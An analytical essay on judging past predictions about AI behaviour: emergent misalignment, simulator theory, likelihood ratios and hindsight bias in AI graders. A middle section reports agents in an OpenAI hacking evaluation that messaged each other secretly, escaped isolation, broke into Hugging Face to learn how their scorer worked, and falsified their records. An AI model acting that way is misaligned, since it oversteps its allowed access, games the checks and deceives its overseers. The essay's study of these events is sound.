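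But that idea was not new in January 2024. The online RLHF Book quotes an essay about Janus's theory that the blogger Scott Alexander published a year earlier. Alexander wrote, "If you punish it for simulating bad characters, it will start simulating good characters." Reversed, this suggests that rewarding a model for acting as a bad character will produce more bad characters, which is closer to emergent misalignment than anything in RogerDearnaley's passage. However, to apply it to insecure code, someone first has to decide that a bad character wrote the code.

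### Which character writes insecure code

In 2026 RogerDearnaley listed the kinds of people who might repeatedly slip security holes into code. A spy might do it, and would behave impeccably otherwise to avoid discovery. An assistant preparing exercises for a computer security professor might also do it, and would be harmless. An internet troll might do it for fun, and would be nasty about everything else too. The troll fits the result best, and RogerDearnaley gave it no more than about 20%.

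This is less damaging than it sounds, because on his account the trained model draws on several characters rather than settling on one. A 20% share for the troll would produce some nasty answers among many normal ones. That is roughly what happened, since by his own summary between 5% and 40% of answers were bad, depending on the question. But he wrote down the 20% figure after those results were public. Simulator theory doesn't settle how large the troll's share should be, so another follower of it might have thought that trolls rarely write code for other people, given them 1%, and expected almost no bad answers.

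RogerDearnaley tried to check his reasoning by describing the behaviour to Claude without naming the experiment. Claude suggested a similar list of motives. Some, such as wanting a way into the system later, would affect only the code, while others, such as contempt for the user, would show up everywhere. Claude recognised emergent misalignment as soon as he mentioned the name, so its training data had presumably included text about the result, which makes this a weaker test of his reasoning.

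He concedes that people often fool themselves into thinking something was obvious, and that nobody guided by simulator theory discovered emergent misalignment, although they could easily have run the experiment a year earlier. He also spoke to two of the researchers who discovered it, Jan Betley and Daniel Tan. Both had read Janus's original post, but they told him that it hadn't guided their work and that the results had surprised them.

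RogerDearnaley thinks this makes the evidence for the theory stronger. He compares the researchers to naturalists who had read Darwin, weren't much influenced by him, and still kept finding specimens that supported him. He has a point, because this counters the suspicion that believers chose experiments that were bound to succeed, though he did choose which of the group's papers to discuss. But it is evidence against foresight, because Betley and Tan knew the theory and the experiment and still didn't expect the result.

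Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted it, and a small survey of researchers before publication also suggested that it was not foreseen. He can't have read every old forum post, so a prediction may have existed, but his statement makes it unlikely that one was well known.

Evans now explains the result in terms that RogerDearnaley would accept. He says an assistant who is malicious about Python code and saintly about everything else would be a very odd character that hardly ever appears in the training text, so a generally bad assistant is a more likely fit. Yet he also says that nobody has a full explanation, and that neural networks can learn very specific habits. Because they can, it was reasonable before February 2025 to expect the model to write bad code and otherwise behave normally.

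### The dispute over the size of the effect

RogerDearnaley says simulator theory predicted the "rough frequency" of the bad answers, among other things. Researchers disagree on how to measure that frequency.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a class project at Georgia Tech, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary material such as customer service, finance and fiction. The students used another language model to grade the answers, as is usual, and the results seemed to show emergent misalignment. When they read the answers, they found that one model trained on fiction had replied to a serious question about scuba diving with a long, rambling comic monologue. Another had given dangerous advice about an electrical socket, apparently out of ignorance. The students then told the judge to count only answers that showed a general change of character. The rates of misalignment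 fell, and they concluded that the finance and fiction data had produced only trace amounts of the effect, on certain types of question.

Betley replied that he had checked the judge by hand on GPT-4o's answers for the original study. He also argued that reporting 15% when the true figure is 5% matters little if one only wants to know whether emergent misalignment exists, but matters a lot when comparing how strong it is across models. This seems right. GPT-4o is also much more capable than Qwen3-4B, so the students' results don't show that the original figures were too high.

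They do show that the rate depends heavily on what the judge counts. According to Evans, it also varies between copies of the same model trained on the same data. A prediction of the rate would have had to specify the model, the questions and the judge. RogerDearnaley gave no figure in January 2024.

### What a vague claim earns

The credit for a correct claim depends on what other people expected. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a theory gave to the result divided by the probability that its rivals gave. It shows how far the result should shift the odds between them:

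new odds = old odds × P(result, if the theory is true) / P(result, if a rival is true)

An exact prediction that comes true can support a theory far more than a vague one, even if the theory implied that the exact prediction would probably fail. In an example with invented numbers, the vague claim is that further training will sometimes make a chatbot behave worse. This has a probability of 0.9 under the theory and 0.6 under its rivals, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who began with even odds should therefore give the theory 60% once the claim comes true. The exact claim is that training a chatbot to write insecure code will make it praise Nazis. This has a probability of 0.2 under the theory and 0.02 under its rivals, a ratio of 10, so someone also starting from even odds should give the theory about 91% if it comes true.

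The exact claim also counts less against the writer when it fails. The ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, for the vague claim and 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, for the exact one. Writers who are willing to state a probability therefore protect themselves better by including details than by avoiding them.

Someone who favoured a rival to simulator theory would not have been surprised if further training made a model behave somewhat worse. As the Georgia Tech students mention, a 2023 paper had already found that training on ordinary instruction-following data could make models less aligned. But that person would not have expected hostility on unrelated subjects, or expected the hostility to disappear when the user had asked for insecure code. Predicting those details would have earned RogerDearnaley's passage a high ratio, but it contains neither.

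RogerDearnaley measures the evidence for simulator theory in bits, each of which doubles the odds. He counts the original result as a moderate number of bits in the theory's favour, and a later OpenAI finding as at least ten, or about 1,000 to 1. OpenAI researchers had rewarded a model for writing insecure code, and when they asked for its thoughts on women and men, it reasoned about playing a "bad boy persona". The finding is striking, but he gets 1,000 to 1 by comparing simulator theory with random chance, and nobody thought that chatbots behave at random. He should have compared it with the best rival theory. He admits elsewhere in the post that he finds it hard to judge what people with other theories would have expected, and the ratio can't be calculated without knowing that.

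Calling a result "obvious" makes this problem worse. If everyone had found emergent misalignment obvious, it would have been likely under the rival theories too, so it would barely favor simulator theory. It is strong evidence for the theory only if it was obvious to people who applied the theory and surprising to everyone else. RogerDearnaley argues that it was, and he could be right, but the only advance applications of the theory he cites are his own and, on the narrower subject of deceit, one in a paper from the same month.

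### What readers take "could" and "might" to mean

These calculations need probabilities, which forum posters rarely give. They write that something "could" or "might" happen, and readers disagree widely about what those words mean.

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 report in which his office called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed numerical ranges for a set of common phrases, but he gave no numbers for "could", "may" and "might", which he kept for things that an analyst can't put odds on.

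The general public interprets such phrases no more consistently. For *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to put numbers on them. Answers for phrases such as "might happen" and "real possibility" varied widely.

Readers' interpretations of "might" vary enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose a writer says that a failure might happen, rival theories imply a 50% chance of it, and it happens. A reader who takes "might" to mean 80% gets a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which favours the writer's theory. A reader who takes it to mean 20% gets 0.4, which counts against the theory. Hindsight will tend to push readers towards the higher probability.

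It's hard to think of a result that would have proved RogerDearnaley wrong in his 4chan example. He wrote that "likely some combination" of three things would follow, ranging from a normal academic paper to a crowd of trolls who mock its author.

### Credit for explaining known results

A defender of simulator theory could reply that a theory can also earn credit for explaining something already known. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure in 1915. Although this was not a forecast, physicists counted it heavily in the theory's favour because Einstein had nothing he could adjust to make the figure fit.

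Simulator theory and the persona selection model have some of this economy. Marks and colleagues use a single rule, about what sort of character a training example implies, to explain why models become malicious after training on insecure code, and why they don't when the user in the training examples asks for such code. The same rule explains why a model trained to give archaic names for birds then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Without the rule, each result would need its own explanation. Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the idea and name Janus among the people who had it earlier, so Janus deserves part of the credit for its economy.

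The comparison with Einstein fails because the theory leaves the choice of character to whoever applies it. There is also an explanation that doesn't involve characters. Research cited by the Georgia Tech students found that a generally misaligned model fits narrow examples of bad behaviour more closely than a narrowly misaligned one does, so training may favour the general solution. The two explanations are compatible, but the second would leave simulator theory with less to explain.

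Marks and colleagues warn that today's tools for looking inside models may be best at reading patterns carried over from a model's original training text. If so, researchers will keep finding recycled characters because those are easiest to detect, and the theory will look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how fully the theory explains AI assistants.

If a theory explains known results, that is a good reason to use it when deciding what to test next. It can also justify an easy precaution, such as asking, before using a batch of training examples, what kind of person would have written them. But it is a poor reason to trust the next warning from someone who holds the theory. To judge such a warning, a developer needs to know how often people using the theory pick the right character before they see the result, and explanations written afterwards can't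 show that.

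## Grading whole documents and communities after an incident

RogerDearnaley wanted credit for one passage, but after a more serious failure in July 2026, other people graded whole documents, and sometimes a whole community, on how well they had predicted it. Nearly all of these grades are for AI safety writers in general. Much of the writing being graded is older than today's chatbots and based on arguments about goals and incentives, so a good grade for it is little evidence for model psychology.

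### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet, and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two outside investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the records. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

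Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved this way. Early reports gave a simple motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But the agents believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in a forbidden way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read those records, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

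This account of the motive is provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

### Rival theories that claim the break-in

Within weeks, people had linked the break-in to several older ideas. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called it a perfect example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. He credited the story of the paperclip maximiser, an AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the world into them. He also credited AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, which had argued that training language models to complete long tasks would give them goals of this kind.

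The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) listed three ideas: specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the letter of an instruction but not its meaning; instrumental goals, such as collecting passwords because they help with many tasks; and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that looked fine in testing pursues the wrong goal once circumstances change. According to a summary attached to the article, all three "fit the same facts". In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, an expert compared AIs to a genie to whom one has to specify wishes exactly. The Institute for Security and Technology analysed this and similar incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, using its own method for spotting warning signs.

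A follower of simulator theory could also claim credit for foreseeing the incident. They could argue that a hacking test implies a hacker character, and that an agent that finds a message board full of excited conspirators will presumably play along. This argument is invented for illustration and was easy to come up with.

Several of these ideas could be true together, but they differ in who deserves credit and what to fix. The findings about motive help to choose between them.

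| Idea | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| A badly specified wish | The agents wanted a passing score | The instructions allowed only the intended weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length |
| Pursuit of task success | They kept looking for ways to pass impossible tasks | Some risked failing their own task to help the others |
| Instrumental goals | They collected passwords and access | Nothing, but a hunt for answers would have fitted equally well |
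| Goal misgeneralisation | Possibly a habit from training, applied in the wrong place | Agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May |

The genie comparison fits worst, because OpenAI had told the agents what it wanted and they tried to get around the checks they expected. Alexander's account mostly still fits despite the change of motive, because the agents were still trying to pass. It fits less well with agents that sacrificed their own chances. He had written that an AI's goals would work at several levels, including a wish for capabilities that bring success in general, and this might cover helping the group. But a theory with several levels can be made to fit many different outcomes. One researcher gave a simpler possible explanation, that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigators did not look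 into this.

Ordinary bad security is also a rival explanation for the break-in. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security, so by OpenAI's account, a theory about what AIs want explains only part of it.

Alexander wrote that none of this was "conceptually new or surprising". A month later Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, listed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* five things she had been very wrong about when she began investigating: the number of agents, the amount of secret messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to help each other, and their efforts to falsify their own records. Both may be right, since he was writing about the general type of failure and she about its details. But a remark quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, that the people who "predicted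 all this will continue to be right", is too broad, because "all this" turned out to include things that a well-informed AI safety researcher hadn't expected even after the first reports.

### Muehlhauser's four documents

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who had taken part in early AI safety discussions himself, asked how prescient that community had really been. He had Claude read four documents from before 2015 and assess them in the light of what people knew by the summer of 2026:

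- Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", drafted in 2006
- Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources
- Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013
- a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

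Muehlhauser's prompt asked roughly how accurate or prescient the document seemed, and which of its claims were most clearly false or uncalibrated. He then told Claude only to check its findings for problems and reformat them. By his summary, Yudkowsky's essay and Bostrom's book were both mostly right about the general form of the problem but mostly wrong about the form the technology would take. Some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, though in AIs unlike the ones Omohundro expected. Assessing the 2013 conversation, Claude called Yudkowsky "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room". Muehlhauser added that he had not vetted the assessments.

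The exercise was better than judging a quotation picked by an admirer, because Claude had each whole document and the prompt asked for mistakes. But "the shape of the problem" is a very loose standard, and it is hard to say what an AI would have had to do in 2026 for Bostrom to have got the shape wrong. We also can't tell from a verdict of "mostly right" how many claims Claude counted or how it weighed them. The verdict on technology matters more than it may seem to, because someone who was wrong about how people would build AI may also have been wrong about why it would misbehave. Omohundro probably deserves more credit for predicting the behavior than for explaining its cause.

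Muehlhauser described the documents as significant, which affects the result. Suppose forty writers had each warned of a different danger before 2015. People would keep citing the few whose danger appeared and forget most of the others. Anyone who later picked out the significant documents would mostly find successes, however carefully they read them.

It is unclear how far this applies here. Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essay were well known long before any AI broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in didn't make them significant. Still, they might be less famous today if AI had stalled. Choosing the works people cited most in 2014 would avoid the problem.

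The timing of the exercise also favours the writers, because Muehlhauser did it in response to a failure that resembled their warnings. In a year without such a failure, their mistakes about technology might have stood out more.

He also had no comparison group. Claude has praised the other side too. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* describes how an earlier version of Claude assessed the predictions of Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models. Claude called his emphasis on AI safety "prescient" and found that many of his main points still held. The post raises the suspicion that Claude likes to say nice things about people. If a grader calls both believers and sceptics prescient, its praise can't help readers decide whom to trust.

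### From good calls to a trusted community

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews went beyond grading predictions to trusting the people who made them. He attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, was dismayed that most people there wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, and wrote an article criticising them. He now thinks he was plainly wrong, and trusts "this specific community of people" much more than he did.

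Matthews cites as evidence people he met that year, including Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who built careers on the belief that AI would matter enormously. He also cites forecasts for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra (the later investigator) and Peter Wildeford, which he calls very accurate, although they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. His last example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion.

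Aschenbrenner's investment figure was too low by a fifth or more, which is very good by the standard of whether he saw a boom coming, but less good for someone planning power stations around it. Matthews also remembers the 2015 conference selectively, as anyone would. He writes that he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to there, and the three people he names all became prominent.

The bigger difficulty is that most of the successes concern how fast AI would improve and how much money it would attract. Someone can be right about those things and wrong about how AI systems will misbehave. None of the successes tests model psychology either, though Askell's work on Claude's personality is close to the subject.

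A community is also hard to grade, because its members disagree and someone has to decide who belongs to it. Matthews acknowledges the disagreement, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. Some early AI safety writers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, took part in their discussions, so the record would look worse if Matthews had drawn the boundary a little wider.

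His conclusion is more modest than his title. He is now extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. His evidence is good enough to support that change, because someone needs a much weaker track record to be worth listening to than to be believed.

The December 2024 forum question *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed* (freedomandutility, 2024) is a simple example of selective crediting. The poster wanted to know whether to take the field's concerns more seriously. Readers replied that people had chosen to let AI "out of the box", that intelligent systems had not automatically turned out moral, and that AIs were really weird, among other things. The question didn't ask for failed predictions, so nobody listed any.

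The answers also gave little evidence. When someone asked what confirmed the claim about weirdness, the reply was that people had talked to models not yet trained on human feedback, which is about as close as the thread came to model psychology. The most useful answer came from a user called Habryka, who said that from 2020 to 2022 he had repeatedly disagreed with machine-learning researchers about whether a model would need some special insight to become aware of its situation. He at least identified people who had expected something else, so we can ask whether his view was more accurate than theirs.

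### Grading a fixed set of predictions

Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, and Eli Lifland instead scored a fixed set of predictions from the scenario, so failed predictions stayed in the count. The predictions were about AI development in general.

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of what he thought would happen. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) made such a count by grading every prediction in the essay for 2022 to 2024.

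| Year | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Kokotajlo was totally correct on 19 of the 35 predictions, or 54%. His success rate fell from 78% on predictions for 2022 to 44% on those for 2024, which matters to anyone relying on his longer forecasts. Quoting only the 19 successes or only the seven failures would have hidden this decline.

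Even with a fixed set, someone has to divide a story into separate predictions, and five sentences about one trend can count as five successes. The grader also knows what happened and may have a stake in the result. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo graded his own essay. The 54% is also hard to judge without knowing how likely well-informed readers in 2021 would have thought the 35 predictions were.

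Other people keep fixed lists of predictions instead of grading one author. *2025 in AI predictions* includes the failed ones, such as a forecast that an AI would score 75% on a very hard exam by the end of the year, when the best AI had reached 37.2%.

### What an AI grader already knows

Having an AI do the grading, as Muehlhauser did with Claude, doesn't remove hindsight. A grader has to know what happened to decide whether a prediction came true, and Claude had that same knowledge when it judged how prescient the documents were. Claude does have the advantages that it can read a long book quickly and took no part in the old arguments, although it graded a conversation that included the head of the company that makes it.

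Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore what they know when forecasting. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and told them to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. Some of the questions had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest were settled too late for any model to have seen them. A model that could ignore what it knew should have done about equally well on both sets.

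The forecasts were judged by their Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction to set their knowledge aside, the models did far better on the questions they had seen. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. Models trained to reason at length were worse at setting their knowledge aside, with a remaining gap of 0.086, against 0.064 for the others.

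The explanation doesn't seem to be that the later questions were harder. People forecasting on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Individual models also got worse at their own cutoff dates. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204, although it was slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that neither had seen.

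Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the problem. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations didn't mention later events, yet the models' forecasts still benefited from knowing about them. A thoughtful assessment of Bostrom that never mentions Hugging Face could likewise be heavily influenced by knowing what happened there.

The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and international affairs, where it closed 33%. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that models find heavily reported events harder to ignore. If so, a grader whose training data included a notorious AI failure would find that failure especially hard to ignore. Their study didn't test judgments of old texts, so applying it here is an inference, but it agrees with experiments in which people also struggled to ignore an outcome. Wijk and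 colleagues noticed a related weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. A model that does this with an essay will tend to find the essay convincing.

Hindsight can also affect the wording of the question, before grading starts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller couldn't yet know that it was no. They also criticise a collection of questions that other researchers wrote from news reports after the events. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that beforehand, and Paleka and colleagues estimate that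 over 90% of the collection had the same fault. Asking whether anyone before 2015 foresaw AI agents breaking out of a test to attack another company raises a somewhat similar problem, because the question describes a failure that happened and nobody writes similar questions about the many that didn't.

Searching for old predictions can introduce hindsight bias, because today's search engines rank old pages partly by what has mattered since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Someone who searches old forum posts for warnings about escaping agents may likewise find the ones that proved right at the top.

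*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the search problem by giving models a frozen archive of Reddit posts and hiding everything written after a chosen date. It also compared each forecast with the prediction market price on that date, which shows roughly what people expected at the time. Eight of nine models forecast better with the archive, but it made forecasts worse where the posts contained only speculation. The method works for recent events that people were betting on. There was no market in 2008 on whether AIs would acquire Omohundro's drives, so there is no price to show how odd his claim seemed at the time.

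### Too little credit for odd predictions

Some AI safety writers make the opposite complaint, that people who predict strange things get too little credit for being right. After the break-in, Alexander wrote that some people dismiss an event as "speculative" even when it is obviously about to happen, and accept it as possible only after it happens. The earlier essay on Read the Sequences contains a similar complaint on behalf of scientists.

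Matthews recalls reasoning in 2015 that if AI were so dangerous, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would be worried about it, and they weren't. He was also biased against anything that sounded like futurism. He now thinks those institutions were either bad at predicting or not very interested in trying. A critic who rejects a claim because of how it sounds, and later calls it obvious, never gives its author a chance to earn credit for it.

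A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argued that if someone predicts ten really surprising things a hundred years ahead and one comes true, that is an amazing record, not a failure. Whether this is right depends on how surprising the predictions were. Suppose the forecaster gave each a 10% chance, everyone else gave each 0.1%, and the outcomes are independent. The probability of exactly one success is then about 39% on the forecaster's view and 1% on everyone else's, so the result favours the forecaster by about 39 to 1. If everyone else had given each prediction a 5% chance, the same result would favour the forecaster by only about 1.2 to 1.

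The complaint is therefore fair to people whose predictions others really thought very unlikely, even if most of those predictions failed. Alexander's version is harder to accept because he also calls the break-in obvious, and if it was obvious, people who expected it that summer deserve little credit. People who expected something similar ten or twenty years earlier, when Matthews and many others thought the whole subject was a distraction, have a stronger claim to credit.

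## Counting unrealised warnings and unforeseen failures

The credit a surprising prediction deserves depends on how many other predictions the same person made, which a list of correct predictions leaves out. Nobody seems to have filled in the whole fourfold table for model psychology, which would count cases by whether someone predicted a failure and whether it happened, so any worked example has to use invented numbers.

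### An invented record, counted in full

Suppose reviewers list 200 ways a chatbot might misbehave, and a writer has warned of 40 of them. Over the next two years, 20 of the 200 occur, including 8 the writer had warned of.

| | Failure | No failure so far | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned of | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Not warned of | 12 | 148 | 7.5% |

An article that printed only the writer's eight successful warnings, each beside the matching news story, would exaggerate the writer's foresight. The full record is less impressive but still good. The behaviours the writer warned of failed 2.7 times as often as the others. Someone who picked 40 behaviours at random would pick four that failed on average, and eight or more only about one time in forty, so the writer probably had some foresight. But the writer did not foresee 12 of the 20 failures (60%), so a developer who tested only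 for the behaviours in the warnings would have missed most of the failures.

The same eight hits could also come from a writer who knew nothing, or worse than nothing.

| Warnings given | Hits | Share of warned behaviours that failed | Share of the others that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 80 | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 120 | 8 | 6.7% | 15% |

An article about the eight hits would read the same in all three cases, but in the last case a developer would do better to test whatever the writer hadn't mentioned.

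With so few hits, small grading errors matter a lot. If hindsight led the reviewers to wrongly accept two vague posts, the writer had only six hits, and random picking would do at least that well almost one time in five. The length of the list matters too. Adding 200 absurd behaviours that nobody warned of and that never happen would cut the failure rate of the unwarned group to 3.3%. The behaviours the writer warned of would then seem to fail six times as often as the others, instead of 2.7 times.

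Counting correct answers doesn't solve this problem. If silence about a behaviour counts as predicting that it won't occur, the writer was right about 156 of the 200 behaviours. A sceptic who predicted that none would occur would have been right about 180 without foreseeing any of the 20 failures.

### Chance matches

A forum might contain fifty claims, each so vague that it has a 5% chance of seeming to fit the next chatbot failure. If the claims are independent, the chance that none seems to fit is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so at least one will seem to fit about 92% of the time. Three or more will seem to fit about 46% of the time, and three matching claims can easily look like a school of thought that predicted the failure.

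Real claims are seldom independent, because people on a forum repeat each other. If the fifty claims were really ten ideas, each posted in five versions that either all matched or all missed, the chance of any match would drop to 40%. But when an idea did match, five posts would match at once, which would look more impressive.

In *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama*, Scott Alexander describes the most successful user of this method, Nostradamus, a 16th-century French physician who published 942 obscure four-line verses, out of order and without dates. In one verse, a young lion pierces an older one's eyes "through a golden cage". In 1559, a count killed King Henry II in a joust with a lance through the visor, and people decided that the verse had meant this. If each of the 942 verses has a 1 in 400 chance of fitting a given event, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will fit.

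Readers have also made the verses seem more prophetic by misreading or misremembering them. The French word for "pastor" in one verse has been taken as the name of Louis Pasteur. In another, something closer to "23 the 6" has been read as "the year '66" and taken to date the Great Fire of London. Experts think it refers to 23 Protestants burned in groups of six during Nostradamus's lifetime. Alexander also clearly remembered reading, in an almanac from the 1970s, a verse that foretold the peaceful end of Soviet communism, but when he looked for it, it wasn't among the 942.

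People who search old forum posts after a failure can read a prediction of it into a vague word without noticing. One way to catch this is to invent a failure and search the same forum for posts that seem to predict it. If this search finds about as many matches as the original one did, the original matches are very weak evidence that anyone foresaw the real failure.

### Forecasters who were right about one big thing

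This problem may apply even to extreme predictions. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a formal model of forecasting, and report that two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal* are consistent with it. NYU Stern's summary of the work, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, explains that forecasters who overreact to signals make more of these extreme predictions.

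In an invented example, a careful forecaster makes one extreme call a year and is right half the time, while an excitable one makes thirty, each with a 4% chance of coming true. The careful forecaster averages 0.5 hits a year and the excitable one 1.2. If there are equally many of each, about 71% of all successful extreme calls come from excitable forecasters, even though 96% of their calls are wrong.

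This depends on there being enough excitable forecasters, and the newspaper forecasts covered only about three years. It also doesn't mean that a successful extreme call counts against a forecaster whose other forecasts are known to be good. But it applies fairly directly to someone introduced as "the person who predicted emergent misalignment". Before trusting that person's next warning, one would want to know how many other strange effects of training they had predicted.

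Even a complete list of predictions may not settle the matter, because people dispute whether their misses count. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades, found that experts whose forecasts had failed often kept their theories. They argued that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that some outside shock had spoiled a sound prediction. Any of these arguments can be true, but the experts were much less ready to admit that their successes had nearly been failures.

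AI safety writers have had a similar argument about their own past. Around 2019, some of them illustrated the alignment problem with a household robot that breaks a vase while cleaning because nobody thought to tell it not to. Critics now say that language models understand such unstated wishes fairly well, and that the field should count this as a failed prediction instead of insisting that this was never the hard part. Some researchers reply that they said at the time that it wasn't the hard part, and a few can point to comments from then warning that a solution for cleaning robots might not work for much more capable systems. The failed prediction shouldn't count against those few, but the reply doesn't help people who left no such comment.

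### What a large count looks like

Arb Research, a consultancy, has tried to count forecasters' wrong predictions as well as their right ones, though not for predictions about AI failures. It collected 475 files of non-fiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, about a third of what they wrote, and extracted every prediction it could find. Contractors then scored hundreds of them. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, and Heinlein around 35% of the time. Arb was less likely to have picked the three for being right, because they are famous for their stories, which the count left out. Some risk of this remains, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to become classic authors.

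Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for prescient claims with no trend to extrapolate from. The ratings matter most for Heinlein, because some of his successes were predictions that nobody would do something that is probably impossible, such as time travel.

The scores were also open to argument. One reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein correct for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb changed the score to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it was a plain miss. Graders can differ by far more. Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7% and objects to his habit of optimistically "rounding up" the facts, while at least one other assessor has called his record mediocre or even fine.

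Arb's count fills in the top row of the fourfold table. It doesn't include the important inventions that Asimov never mentioned, so it can't show what share of the future he foresaw.

### A miss in model psychology

Personality questionnaires are the clearest place to look for failed predictions in model psychology itself. Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists give to people, especially tests of "Big Five" traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The same model tends to give similar answers each time. If those answers describe a real disposition, they should predict the model's behaviour.

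In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared how 12 models trained as assistants described themselves with how they behaved on tasks measuring risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two kinds of honesty. To measure sycophancy, they asked a model for its view on a moral dilemma, asked again after presenting a user's contrary opinion, and noted whether it switched. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable, but had little consistent effect on whether it gave in to users.

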